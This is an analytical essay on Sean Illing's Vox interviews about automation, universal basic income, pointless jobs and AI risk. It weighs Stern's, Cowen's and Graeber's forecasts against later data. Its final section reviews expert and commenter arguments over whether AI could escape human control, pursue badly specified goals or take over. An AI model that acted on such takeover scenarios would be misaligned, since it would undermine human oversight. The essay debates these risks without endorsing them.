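# Sean Illing's written Vox interviews on technology, work and the risks of AI

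## Illing's job at Vox and how the interviews were made

Sean Illing is an American journalist who joined the news and opinion site Vox in 2016 as its interviews writer. Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias had started Vox in 2014 to practise explanatory journalism, which gives readers the background to a story along with the news. Illing interviewed scholars, authors and activists, often about a new book, and published the conversations as questions and answers. Many of these written interviews were about politics or history, and others were about technology, including the jobs that machines might take over, search engine results, the future of biotechnology and the dangers of artificial intelligence. Since 2021 Illing has also hosted a Vox podcast, now called *The Gray Area*.

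Illing trained as a political theorist. He grew up in Biloxi, Mississippi, served in the US Air Force as a paramedic, and in 2014 finished a doctorate at Louisiana State University, where he also taught as an adjunct, a lecturer without a permanent post. He told the rest of the story in June 2017, in Bayou Brief's *An Interview With Vox's Sean Illing*. The interviewer, Lamar White, was a friend who had once recommended him to contacts at the online magazines Salon and Slate, so the questions are friendly.

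Illing told White that he left the university because "academia decided it didn't need me." Few departments wanted political philosophers. His wife encouraged him to blog and freelance, and the writer Bob Mann helped him place a column on climate change. Scott Eric Kaufman, who wrote for Salon from outside Baton Rouge, also helped him get started. Illing became a staff writer at Salon and then moved to Vox. He told Bayou Brief that he sometimes wondered whether the doctorate had been worth it, but that it had made him "a better thinker, writer and skeptic" and that he owed the Vox job to his academic background.

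His training shows in his questions. In Illing's *Andy Stern spent his career organizing workers* (2016), an interview with a former union president about machines and jobs, Illing speaks twelve times. He asks about the American dream, the politics of welfare and the tie between work and identity, but never how a driverless truck works or whether the technology will arrive on schedule. In Illing's *Bullshit jobs*, the anthropologist David Graeber proposed that people could simply work less, and Illing replied that Marx had made the same critique in the 19th century. Questions like these draw out what the guest thinks a good society would look like, but they give little help to a reader who wants to know whether a forecast was technically sound.

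### From phone call to published text

Illing opens the interviews with a few paragraphs on the guest and the book, and sometimes gives his opinion of it. He found Graeber's book largely persuasive but in places "overly simplistic". A one-line notice about editing comes next, followed by the conversation. The notice in the Stern interview reads "edited for length and clarity". The notices in the Graeber interview and in *How search engines are making us more racist*, Illing's April 2018 interview with Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor of communication, use the phrase "lightly edited transcript".

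Kristen Ghodsee, a scholar of Eastern Europe whom Illing interviewed in 2018, wrote on her website that the two had talked "for a whole hour on the phone" and that Illing had condensed the call into "something short and readable". She was pleased with the result and called him an excellent interlocutor. People speak at about 150 words a minute in conversation, so an hour yields around 9,000 words. The Graeber interview has fewer than 2,000, including the introduction. If that call lasted about as long as Ghodsee's, which nothing confirms, readers saw perhaps a fifth of it. "Lightly edited" would then describe only the sentences Illing kept.

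The interviews do not mark where text was cut. In the Graeber interview, an editor evidently added the word "an" in square brackets to mend a sentence, but no dots or gaps show where material was removed. The wording of a question can also differ between copies. In one copy of the Stern interview, Illing asks for the "strongest objection" to Stern's proposal and then for the most compelling counterargument. In Afflictor's *Sean Illing*, a blog's collection of excerpts from his interviews, he asks only for the counterargument. Stern's answer is the same in both. Vox may have revised the article after publishing it, or someone may have altered the text while copying it. The difference is trivial here, but it is a reason not to base an argument on the exact wording of a question.

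### What a reader can learn from such a text

A written Q&A is good evidence of the interviewer's choices and of what the guest was prepared to claim in public, usually in plainer language than the book. Illing raised difficulties in several ways. He asked Stern to name the best argument against Stern's own position. With Noble, he attributed the objection to other people ("I'm sure some people will counter"). With Graeber, he spoke for himself, beginning one question "Here's why I struggle" and then saying he had no idea how to bring about the change Graeber wanted.

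Illing sometimes makes a statement in the interviews instead of asking a question. He told Noble, for example, that search algorithms cement assumptions about which information is worth knowing, and she continued from there. He also makes claims in his introductions. In the one to the Stern interview, he gives his own forecast about driverless trucks, in nearly the same terms Stern uses later. Anyone quoting these interviews therefore needs to check who is speaking.

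Missing material is harder to interpret. Where Illing lets a doubtful statement pass, he may have agreed with it, or he may have challenged it in a part of the call that he later cut. Evidence may also have been cut. Stern refers to "lots of reputable research" on automation and gives a figure for the jobs that technology could eliminate, but he names no study. Columbia Business School, in an article about the same book, reports that Stern had data behind his predictions and cites estimates by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, and by two Oxford professors. Stern may well have mentioned his sources on the phone, or he may not have, and Illing may not have asked.

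The interviews also don't show whether anyone at Vox checked a guest's numbers. None of the three notices about editing mentions fact-checking, but it may still have happened, since news sites seldom describe it in the article itself. A figure in one of these interviews is supported only by the guest's word until someone finds it in another source.

### The technology interviews

A few terms come up repeatedly. *Automation* is the use of machines or software to do tasks people were paid to do. A *universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every adult. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. An *existential risk* is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

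The table lists written pieces on technology, taken broadly, for which a copy or an excerpt names Illing as the interviewer.

| Date | Guest | Book | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tyler Cowen, economist | None named | The internet, self-driving vehicles, technology and politics |
| October 2016 | Andy Stern, former union president | *Raising the Floor* | Automation and UBI |
| Late 2016 or 2017 | Michael Bess, historian | *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* | Bioengineering and human enhancement |
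| 2017 | 17 experts, one question each | None | How worried to be about AI |
| Autumn 2017 | James Scott, anthropologist | *Against the Grain* | Early farming, the first states and the costs of civilization |
| April 2018 | Safiya Umoja Noble, professor of communication | *Algorithms of Oppression* | Bias in search engines |
| 2018 | David Graeber, anthropologist | *Bullshit Jobs* | Pointless work in an age of automation |

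Some of these dates are estimates. Afflictor lists its posts newest first. The post on Stern refers to the November 2016 election as just past, and the post on Cowen is older, so the Cowen interview dates from 2016, Illing's first year at Vox. The post on Bess falls between those on Stern and Scott, and the blogger's remarks about disaster relief in Puerto Rico place the Scott post in the autumn of 2017 or soon after. The Graeber interview probably dates from around 2018, because Illing introduced *Bullshit Jobs* as new, and the magazine Jacobin called it Graeber's latest book when it published his *The Rise of Bullshit Jobs* in June 2018.

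New York University's engineering school lists Illing's survey of experts, *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence*, under 22 February 2018, but Vox first published it in 2017. In this piece, unlike the others, Illing put a single question to AI researchers, roboticists, physicists and social scientists and printed their replies, so it has many more contributors and much less back-and-forth than an ordinary Q&A.

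Illing also covered subjects other than technology. *Sean Illing*, a list of his articles on the history site Bunk, includes interviews about the Electoral College, television's part in the rise of Donald Trump, and how schools teach the history of racism. The last appeared in June 2021, a month before Illing took up the podcast.

### The podcast

Klein hosted *The Ezra Klein Show* for Vox until he left for the New York Times. Axios' *Ezra Klein and Lauren Williams are leaving Vox* (2020) reported that the show would end, but that its production staff would stay and Vox would launch a new interview programme the following year. That programme was the podcast *Vox Conversations*. In July 2021 Vox "reintroduced" it, which implies that it was already running, with Illing and his colleague Jamil Smith as the new hosts. Illing hosted on Mondays, Smith hosted every other Thursday, and guest hosts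 filled the remaining Thursdays.

In the announcement of their show, Illing and Smith (2021) said they had strong views and expected listeners to hear them, but promised "attempts to probe, not preach". They aimed to dig into the ideas behind a question rather than win a debate, and wrote that a good conversation requires a willingness "to be changed by it". These are stated aims from two people promoting a show, but they fit the written interviews fairly well. Illing tends to raise an objection, hear the answer and move on without pressing for a concession.

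In October 2022 the programme changed its name again. Vox's *Introducing The Gray Area* (2022), a two-minute trailer released on 11 October, invited listeners to "Resist certainty, embrace ambiguity" and named Illing as the only host. In the episode Vox (2022) released two days later, he challenged his guest's claim that a more scientific approach to politics would make many social problems easier to solve.

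Illing wrote interviews and hosted a podcast at the same time for at least a year. Notes on Podbean, a podcast platform, for a July 2022 episode of Klein's New York Times show still describe him as Vox's interviews writer and say he hosts *Vox Conversations* as part of that job. His later title was senior correspondent, according to *Sean Illing*, Tulane University's speaker biography for its book festival.

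All these programmes seem to have used the same feed, the list of episodes to which a listener subscribes. The feed's page at its hosting company, Vox Media's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing*, still has "theezrakleinshow" in its web address. The number of episodes also suggests a shared feed. Million Podcasts' *The Gray Area with Sean Illing*, a directory entry, dates the show from June 2021 and gives 834 episodes up to 12 June 2026. Two episodes a week without a break since Illing started would come to little more than 500. Trailers and repeats could account for some of the extra episodes, but hardly for 300. The older episodes are Klein's, so someone searching under the present title could easily credit Illing with conversations he had no part in.

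Besides Klein's interviews, those by Smith and by colleagues who filled in as host should also be set aside. For example, the feed includes a conversation between the Vox writer Zack Beauchamp and the law professor Jamal Greene, recorded in July 2021. For episodes before October 2022, the interviewer has to be identified from the episode description because the show's name alone isn't enough.

Podcast listeners get far more of a conversation than readers of the written Q&As did. Episodes from 2022 on the Vox Media page mostly last between 45 minutes and an hour, close to the full length of the phone call that Ghodsee described. Vox also offers transcripts of *The Gray Area*, but these may have gaps because producers edit podcasts too. Ghodsee, who had already done a written Q&A, returned as a podcast guest in August 2023. In *My interview with the amazing Sean Illing for the Gray Area podcast*,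 she pointed her readers to the recording and the transcript.

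## Automation and the future of work, 2016 to 2018: Cowen, Stern and Graeber

Cowen, an economist, thought new technology would make the economy more productive but worried that it might also lead to war. Stern, who had run one of the largest unions in the United States, thought millions of people would lose their jobs to automation and wanted the government to pay everyone a basic income. Graeber, an anthropologist, thought machines could already do most of the hard work, but people still spent 40 hours a week in the office because employers kept inventing jobs for them.

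### Tyler Cowen, September 2016

Cowen teaches at George Mason University and writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok. He linked to the interview there in a short post, *Vox interviews me* (2016), which names Illing. The post went up on 28 or 29 September, because Marginal Revolution's September archive (2016) places it between Wednesday's and Thursday's links in the week of the first Clinton–Trump debate. A year later, the link site RealClearPolicy listed a Cowen interview on matching topics, *Tyler Cowen Wishes You Didn't Believe in Progress* (2017). The interview's introduction mentions a book that Cowen published in 2017. Vox may have reissued the old interview with a new opening, though RealClearPolicy names neither Vox nor Illing.

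Illing asked short questions on many subjects, including Karl Marx and Kanye West, and got short answers. Cowen said the internet was "great for weirdos", who like handling information, but that people still overrated it. He expected the next productivity boom to come when software began to change the physical world. When Illing asked what the next major breakthrough would be, Cowen said it would be self-driving vehicles if the answer had to fit in a headline. He thought a gradual merging of software and hardware in ordinary devices would matter more, though it would never have a name and people would soon take it for granted. Illing asked if he meant the singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition, and Cowen said it would be nothing like that.

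In a Bloomberg column the same week, Cowen predicted that driverless cars would help the suburbs most, because commuters could work or watch television on the way. The blog Afflictor doubted this, since avoiding a commute has probably never been people's main reason for living in a city.

Driverless cars did arrive, but slowly. In an early 2017 session on Reddit, Cowen said they were "still quite a while away in their most potent form", because the whole infrastructure would have to change. By 2026 they were carrying passengers in American cities from Los Angeles to Nashville, according to *Why Are We Still Driving?* (Douthat, 2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Cowen picked a technology that works, but chatbots reached far more people first. His other answer, about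 software in devices, is too vague to mark right or wrong.

The productivity boom is harder to find. In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview from after chatbots had come into offices, Hellermark asked why such capable models hardly showed up in national economic data. Cowen answered that a worker can now finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes with Claude and keeps the saved time as leisure, which nobody measures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, which is respectable growth but not a boom.

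Cowen thinks much more highly of AI than he once did. Around 2019, in Brown Political Review's *BPR Interviews*, he called it "a bit better than a glorified cash register". But he still rejects the most dramatic forecasts. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would not bring explosive economic growth.

Illing also asked whether technology was outpacing politics in dangerous ways. "Of course it is," Cowen replied. He said the last time this happened, it ended in two world wars, because people try to use new technologies for conquest and extortion. He did not predict what would happen this time, but thought people might well come to miss the present "relative technological stagnancy."

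The historical evidence only partly supports Cowen. He had reviewed a book by the economist Robert Gordon, who treats 1870 to 1970 as an exceptional century of invention, and in the passage that Afflictor excerpted he largely agreed with Gordon's account. That century includes both world wars, but also the 25 years after 1945, when technology advanced very fast and no third world war followed. New weapons may make wars more destructive without making them more likely, and Cowen doesn't distinguish between these effects in his brief answer.

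Cowen was partly joking when he named the belief in progress as the most dangerous idea in history, though readers of the printed Q&A could not hear his tone. By the time Brown Political Review reminded him of the answer, he had become an advocate of "progress studies", research into the causes of economic growth. He explained that he had been teasing Vox, because he thought its writers said "progress" when they meant progressive politics.

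### Andy Stern, October 2016

Stern began as a welfare caseworker in the 1970s and went to his first union meeting for the free pizza, according to BuzzFeed. He became president of the Service Employees International Union and resigned in 2010. He told Illing that union membership had fallen from one worker in three to one in 16 during his career, and that he needed another way to improve workers' lives. The second figure is too low for the workforce as a whole, since about one worker in eight was a union member in 2010, or one in 14 in private companies, according to official statistics. Illing did not question the figure in the published text.

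The interview was out by 17 October 2016, when readers of the technology news site Slashdot began arguing about it under the heading *Do We Need To Plan For a Future Without Jobs*.

Stern's argument begins with the speed of technological change. He said machines and AI would take over a large share of the tasks people do, and that 5 million jobs could disappear by the end of the decade. His main example was driverless trucks, which he expected within five or six years. In the United States, 3.5 million people operate trucks, another 5 million support them, and truck driving is the most common job in 29 states. Illing's introduction cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that autonomous technology would save the freight industry $168 billion a year, nearly half of it by cutting staff.

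Stern said that AI and robots let companies replace labour with capital, so the owners of the machines get richer and workers lose bargaining power. Unions used to push some of the money back towards workers, but they had become too weak. In 30 years, he said, the country would look like *The Hunger Games*, with a small, very successful group at the centre and everyone else at the margins.

His answer was a monthly UBI for each working-age American. Columbia Business School says he proposed $1,000 a month in *Raising the Floor*. He described the UBI as a supplement to work that would give people some security, keep them spending, and let them start a business or raise children. Some of the money would come from turning existing programmes such as food stamps and housing aid into cash. He thought a UBI would also recognise unpaid work, such as looking after a parent or coaching a children's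 team.

Stern wanted to prepare for mass unemployment without claiming to know it was coming. When Illing asked whether people who expected displaced workers to find new jobs were too optimistic, Stern said they weren't, but that theirs was "just one scenario." This makes a UBI a kind of insurance, which can be sensible even for someone who doesn't expect a disaster. Whether it is worth buying depends partly on its cost, which Illing never asked about.

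### The objections

When Illing asked for the best counterargument to a UBI, Stern chose the Protestant work ethic. He said that Americans haven't worked out what to do if they don't work for money, and that people with jobs feel that those without them shouldn't get a reward. This was a fairly comfortable objection for Stern to pick, because it explains why voters might reject a UBI but gives no reason to think that one would fail if they accepted it.

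Illing replied that conservatives would see a UBI as an extension of the welfare state, but that there was also "a deeply conservative argument" for it. Stern agreed, and named Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman and Charles Murray as supporters who preferred giving people cash to running a welfare bureaucracy. But supporters disagreed about what a UBI should replace. Stern acknowledged that some would abolish every welfare programme, including Social Security and Medicare, while he wanted to blend a UBI with part of the existing system. A poor pensioner could fare much better under one version than the other.

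Readers on Slashdot left 917 comments, several of them about the cost. One reader divided all federal revenue by the number of citizens and got just over $10,000 each, which is less than Stern's $12,000 a year and would leave nothing for Medicare. Stern's plan covers fewer people, but paying roughly 200 million working-age Americans would still cost $2.4 trillion a year, when the federal government was collecting about $3.3 trillion. Cowen also raised the cost in his Reddit session, and said a UBI might suit Denmark or New Zealand but a country with so many immigrants would hardly tolerate one.

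Other commenters predicted that a UBI would only push up prices. That could happen if the government created new money for the payments. If it taxed some people to pay others, total spending would change much less, though rents might still rise where housing is scarce. Another commenter pointed out that disabled people have extra costs that a flat payment would not cover, which is a good reason not to replace every existing benefit with a UBI.

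In another of the highest-rated comments, a reader rejected Stern's diagnosis and argued that American jobs were disappearing because companies were hiring cheaper workers abroad. Others replied that companies would soon automate that work too.

### Jobs and trucks since 2016

Stern was more certain than his evidence justified. McKinsey estimated that existing technology could do more than 45% of the work Americans perform, and the Oxford professors estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk. Columbia Business School treats the figures as roughly matching, but the first is a share of work and the second is a share of jobs. An accountant who hands half her tasks to a machine may keep her job and take on more clients.

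Stern's figure of 5 million has a similar problem. In January 2016 the World Economic Forum forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs by 2020 across 15 large economies combined. If Stern got his number there, he made an international estimate sound like an American one.

American employment grew instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 145 million payroll jobs in October 2016 and about 152 million at the end of 2019. The number fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic, but it had passed its pre-pandemic level well before 2025. These are net totals, so machines could have eliminated 5 million jobs while employers created others. But Stern forecast an economy with far fewer jobs, and that had not happened by the date he gave.

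Stern was wrong about trucks as well. He cited Uber's cars in Pittsburgh and convoys of trucks in Europe as evidence, but these still had people in the driver's seat. Reason, a libertarian magazine, dismissed as nonsense the fear that 3.5 million truckers would lose their work overnight, and said the full transition was 30 or more years away. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without drivers, three or four years after Stern's date and on a very small scale. The bureau counted about 1.9 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and 2.2 million in 2024. This is a narrower group than Stern's 3.5 million, but the one that driverless freight threatens most directly. Illing had made the same forecast in his introduction, with an even earlier date, so he was badly placed to challenge Stern's.

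Stern may still be right about the longer run. AI can now do office work that no machine could do in 2016, and Polychroniou links the growing support for a UBI to this threat to jobs in *Backing for Universal Basic Income Is Growing*.

### Trials of cash payments

Stern later discussed his proposal with Elizabeth Rhodes, who was running basic-income experiments for the start-up investor Y Combinator, in O'Reilly's *Is it time for a universal basic income?*. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes her main trial, which gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, the amount Stern had proposed, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who received the larger sum worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group and used much of the time for leisure. In a German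 trial whose results were published in 2025, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as much as those who got nothing.

Most people who get a basic income keep working, so Stern was right to call it a supplement. The trials can't settle the rest of his case, because recipients knew the money would stop and nobody had to pay higher taxes for it. Jobs were also still available, whereas Stern wanted a basic income for a country where they weren't.

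The blogger at Afflictor worried about such a country in *It's Just An Alien Concept*, a post written just after the 2016 election. He agreed with Stern that the candidates should have talked about automation, and expected it to hit the working-class voters most drawn to Trump. But "What would we do with all that free time?" he asked, and added that he almost shuddered. Many people who depended on Medicare and Social Security had just voted for a party that he believed wanted to end those programs, and he imagined the trouble people might cause once they were guaranteed food and shelter. He offered no evidence that secure people vote worse than insecure ones. His question about free time is better, and Graeber had an answer to it.

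### David Graeber, 2018

Graeber taught at the London School of Economics and had helped lead the Occupy Wall Street protests. He first described pointless jobs in a 2013 article for a small left-wing magazine, and his book *Bullshit Jobs* followed in May 2018, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. The interview probably dates from that spring or summer.

Graeber told Illing that a bullshit job is one that even the person doing it can't justify, although they have to pretend there is a reason for it. His examples included corporate lawyers, public relations consultants and telemarketers. Such jobs are often respected and well paid. He distinguished them from bad jobs, which are hard or poorly paid but often useful. He suggested testing a job by imagining that the people who do it vanished. Everyone would notice if teachers or garbage collectors were gone, but nobody would be worse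 off without the holders of bullshit jobs.

The definition and the test can give different results. A compliance officer whose work prevents problems may feel useless because nothing ever goes wrong. The Economist's Bartleby column *Are you stuck in a "bullshit job"?* complained that Graeber had combined two categories of role. His written definition covers work that is "pointless, unnecessary or pernicious", so it includes a lobbyist who gets a harmful law passed, even though that work has an effect.

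Illing asked how this could happen under capitalism, since a free market ought to eliminate unnecessary jobs. Graeber blamed political pressure from all sides to create jobs, whether or not they are useful, and rich people's habit of paying others to add to their glory. He gave a fuller explanation in his book, which Christopher Pollard summarised in Sapiens' *Revisiting the Spiritual Violence of BS Jobs*. Managers gain status, and often pay, from the number of people under them, so they collect subordinates as feudal lords collected retainers, even while they cut the staff who do the main work. One small publisher hired a receptionist to look like a real company, though the phone rang perhaps once a day.

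Graeber collected more than 250 testimonies of this kind. They show that such jobs exist and how people feel in them, but not how common the jobs are, because he had asked for accounts from people who thought their jobs were meaningless.

Illing asked whether the exchange was so bad, since the useful jobs lost to machines had been harder and more tedious than today's office jobs. Graeber replied that society could have replaced them with no jobs at all. He said John Maynard Keynes had predicted a 15-hour week by the end of the twentieth century, and that it would have been possible. Keynes, writing in 1930, was in fact looking a hundred years ahead. Wikipedia's article records the objection that people do work fewer hours than in 1930 and live far better. Some of the gain from machines therefore went into leisure and some into goods, so pointless jobs are a smaller part of the reason the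 15-hour week never arrived.

Graeber also disputed the worry that people without work would spend their time drinking beer and watching television. He said peasants worked two or three hours a day outside the harvest and found plenty to do. Illing answered that those societies had radically different cultures and values. That is a fair reply, because a villager's neighbours were free at the same time, while someone out of work in a modern city may be alone all day.

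Illing then asked if Graeber wanted employed rich people to subsidise unemployed people who weren't rich. Graeber disliked the word subsidy because, he said, people at home and in volunteer work already produce perhaps half of society's value without pay. He supported a basic income but would accept other ways of meeting basic needs. Stern recommended much the same policy because he feared there would be too few jobs, whereas Graeber thought there were too many. The employment figures fit Graeber's view better than Stern's, but they are equally consistent with the ordinary view that most new jobs are useful.

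Graeber told The Economist that 37 to 40% of workers say their jobs make no difference. The lower figure comes from a British YouGov poll, which Romeo (2018) also quoted in *Nearly Half of You Reading This Have Bullshit Jobs*. According to Wikipedia, 63% of respondents in the same poll called their jobs personally fulfilling, which contradicts Graeber's claim that most people hate their work.

Later researchers asked different questions and found fewer workers who thought their jobs were useless. YouGov had asked whether people's jobs made a meaningful contribution to the world, which even someone with a useful job, such as a plumber, might doubt. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, used a European survey that asked workers how often they felt they were doing useful work. In 2015 about 5% answered rarely or never, a smaller share than ten years earlier. Cleaners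 and refuse collectors, whose work Graeber considered essential, were more likely to give that answer than many office workers. The researchers attributed feelings of uselessness to bad management.

Simon Walo (2023), in *'Bullshit' After All?*, found more support for Graeber. Among about 1,800 American workers, 19% rarely or never felt that their jobs were useful to society. People in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to feel this way, even after Walo controlled for working conditions. Graeber seems to have been partly right about which jobs feel pointless, but the American share is about half the one he quoted.

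## The 2017 article that asked 17 experts how worried to be about AI

By 2017, some scientists and business leaders feared that AI might one day escape human control and wipe out humanity. In *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence*, Illing put that question to 17 experts and sorted their answers by how worried they were.

Vox published the article in March 2017. The economist Scott Sumner replied on 14 March on EconLog, a blog at the economics site Econlib, and called the article "recent". New York University gives a later date, which may be the date of an update.

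At least six of the contributors are known: Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University; Andy Nealen, a computer scientist at New York University; Lawrence Krauss, a physicist then at Arizona State University; Sebastian Thrun, who had led Google's driverless car project; the psychologist Steven Pinker; and Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's research on deep learning. The last three names come from Mark Bahner, a reader who answered several contributors one by one in the comments under Sumner's post.

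None of the six seemed very worried, but they are not a fair sample of the 17. Universities publicised their own professors' answers, and Sumner picked Caplan's because he disagreed with it. Illing's subtitle quotes someone more anxious: "We should take seriously the possibility that things could go radically wrong."

### Reasons for staying calm

Nealen told Illing he was concerned about the "growing pains" of technological progress, but "much more excited and vigilant than anxious and concerned". This describes his mood more than it makes an argument, and Illing's format left little room to ask which growing pains he meant.

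Krauss told Illing that AI was "both terrifying and exciting", since it might free people for more fulfilling activities or cause massive unemployment. He also worried that hacking could make online information unreliable and weaken national infrastructure. He wanted people to explore the good and bad possibilities early, because the future would arrive "whether we like it or not". Arizona State posted this answer under Illing's headline without naming Vox, but it fits Bahner's reply to Krauss, which begins by agreeing that the future is coming. Two years earlier, in *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) had written that he didn't share most concerns about thinking machines. He had either become warier since then or given Illing a more balanced version of the same view.

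Ng's best-known argument is about timing. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, quotes him comparing worry about superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He evidently made the same comparison in the Vox article, because Bahner replied that the danger would come at most a few decades after AI began taking jobs, far sooner than overpopulation on Mars.

The comparison works only if superintelligence is very distant and nobody needs to prepare for it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had already disputed the second assumption in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They were answering Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, who had polled his colleagues and concluded that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell said the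 philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had prompted the dispute, argued that the consequences could be extremely bad and that work to prevent them should start early, without ever claiming that such systems were imminent.

Pinker's answer to Illing apparently mentioned enslavement by machines, since Bahner told him that extinction would be worse. Pinker explains his doubts about such stories at greater length in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Evolution gave humans both, but an engineer can build intelligence without that desire.

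A commenter on Econlib called RPLong made much the same point, saying that a learning algorithm has no will to live. Another reader, Edan Maor, had already replied to a commenter who thought many people confuse AI with artificial consciousness. Maor argued that a machine that pursues its goals better than people pursue theirs will get its way whether or not it is conscious, so the outcome depends on which goals people give it. His argument is stronger than RPLong's because it assumes nothing about machine desires, though it does assume that people may specify the goals badly. Pinker thinks competent engineers would test a system before giving it any power.

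Caplan wrote that "AI is no more scary than the human beings behind it" because, like domesticated animals, it is designed to serve its creators' interests. He thought AI in North Korean hands would be frightening in the same way North Korean missiles are, but he called stories in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid".

The comparison with animals is the weak part of this argument. Breeders needed many generations to make dogs safe, and dogs still bite people. Dogs are also less intelligent than their owners, while the dispute is about machines that may be more intelligent than theirs. The commenter roystgnr pointed out that programmers constantly write code that does something they didn't intend. He jokingly proposed banning AI researchers from coding after their first bug, which optimists should accept because they expected no bugs.

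### Sumner's reply

Sumner saw a danger in AI even without the stories that Caplan called paranoid. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be only as bad as the people behind it, but said this was no comfort because some people are extremely bad. His example was the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs because he thought the Industrial Revolution had been a mistake. A future extremist might decide that humans were a threat to the natural world and use AI to get rid of them.

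The missile comparison made Sumner even more nervous. Governments control missiles, and even the North Korean leadership can expect retaliation if it fires one. The threat of retaliation won't stop an extremist who would gladly die for the animal kingdom. Sumner said he was already more frightened of a nuclear bomb smuggled into New York in a bale of marijuana than of a missile. He asked whether the plan was to let only governments use AI, or whether people like Caplan assumed that it could never become a weapon of mass destruction.

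Sumner distrusted the second assumption because scientists had been wrong about what was impossible. A professor of biotechnology had told him that nobody would ever clone a human, and within two years scientists had cloned a sheep. David Deutsch, the physicist who came up with quantum computers, had assumed that nobody would ever manipulate a single atom as precisely as his Oxford colleagues later did. The sheep is a poor example, because nobody has verifiably cloned a human since. Experts also predict things that don't happen on time, as Stern did with driverless trucks. Sumner's examples are a reason to distrust confident forecasts in general, including alarming ones.

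Sumner's last argument was about the article itself. He said journalists could compile a long list of very smart people who were not worried about AI and another of very smart people who thought it could end humanity. Experts in economics disagree in the same way about the minimum wage, which he took to mean that nobody knew enough to say who was right. If the same was true of a threat to human existence, he said, "then I'm very worried". He said he would feel reassured only when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Bostrom did. He added that he was not opposing AI, only asking people to take the threat seriously, and that he was not competent to say what they should do about it.

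Sumner's argument depends on very high stakes as well as disagreement among experts. Disagreement over the minimum wage, for example, presumably doesn't frighten him. But if informed people can't rule out a disaster that would kill everyone, even a small chance of it deserves attention, just as passengers would refuse to board a plane if half the engineers thought it might crash. Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019) likewise suggests that the experts' failure to agree could itself be a problem. It discusses two books similar in format to Illing's article, including *Possible Minds*, a collection by 25 contributors that includes Pinker's essay.

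A commenter called Joe objected that a world full of thinking machines might be terrible, but might also be a wonderful civilisation of beings as complex as humans. He wanted researchers to find out which before anyone tried to influence the outcome. This is a fair objection to stopping AI, but a weak one against Sumner, who only asked people to take the risk seriously. A society can't recover from extinction, but if it waits, it can still have the good outcome later.

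### Were the worried people experts?

Several readers attacked Sumner's list of worriers. One, Gordon, noted that it consisted of a physicist, a philosopher and two technologists who had not worked extensively on AI. He compared them to the computer experts who warned about Y2K, the fear that software would fail on 1 January 2000 because it stored years as two digits. He said the people who wrote code with dates in it were mostly calm, and nobody heard from them. He wanted to hear from "truly AI experts" who worked in the field, and said he would be concerned if they were. Y2K is a less comforting precedent than Gordon thought, because companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software beforehand.

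Sumner answered on 14 March that he would expect people who work on AI to be calm even if there were hidden dangers. The next day he told a commenter called mbka that specialists concentrate on what they currently have trouble doing, while a generalist may look further ahead. mbka had some sympathy with this and suggested asking sociologists, psychologists and science fiction writers, but still distrusted celebrity technologists.

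The first answer is reasonable up to a point. People who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to spend their careers on it, and people who work on it have an income to protect. But if Sumner can't be reassured when the people building AI are calm, their opinion can only ever add to his worry. He also didn't say how to tell a hidden danger from an imaginary one.

He could have replied more simply that some builders *were* worried. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* said that "genuine" AI researchers did not expect superintelligence to sneak up on them, and cited Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed researchers who took the risk seriously. They included Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and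 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Both articles were available to Sumner and his readers in 2017. Bengio later changed his mind, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Another commenter, Joe W, found a more awkward problem. He quoted Hawking, Musk and Gates to show that they feared machines with superhuman intelligence, which Sumner had just said he did not fear. Sumner feared people who would use AI to kill, so he had cited experts on one danger to support his concern about another. His argument about the lone extremist doesn't depend on those experts, but his argument from disagreement does, because the two camps he described disagreed mainly about an AI takeover.

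### What surveys of AI researchers found

A journalist can always find contributors on both sides, so a split among 17 chosen people reveals little about how a field is divided. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a proper survey with Dafoe and others in 2016 and published the results in 2017. They contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and got 352 responses. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each participant received a random subset of the questions, so far fewer people answered some of them.

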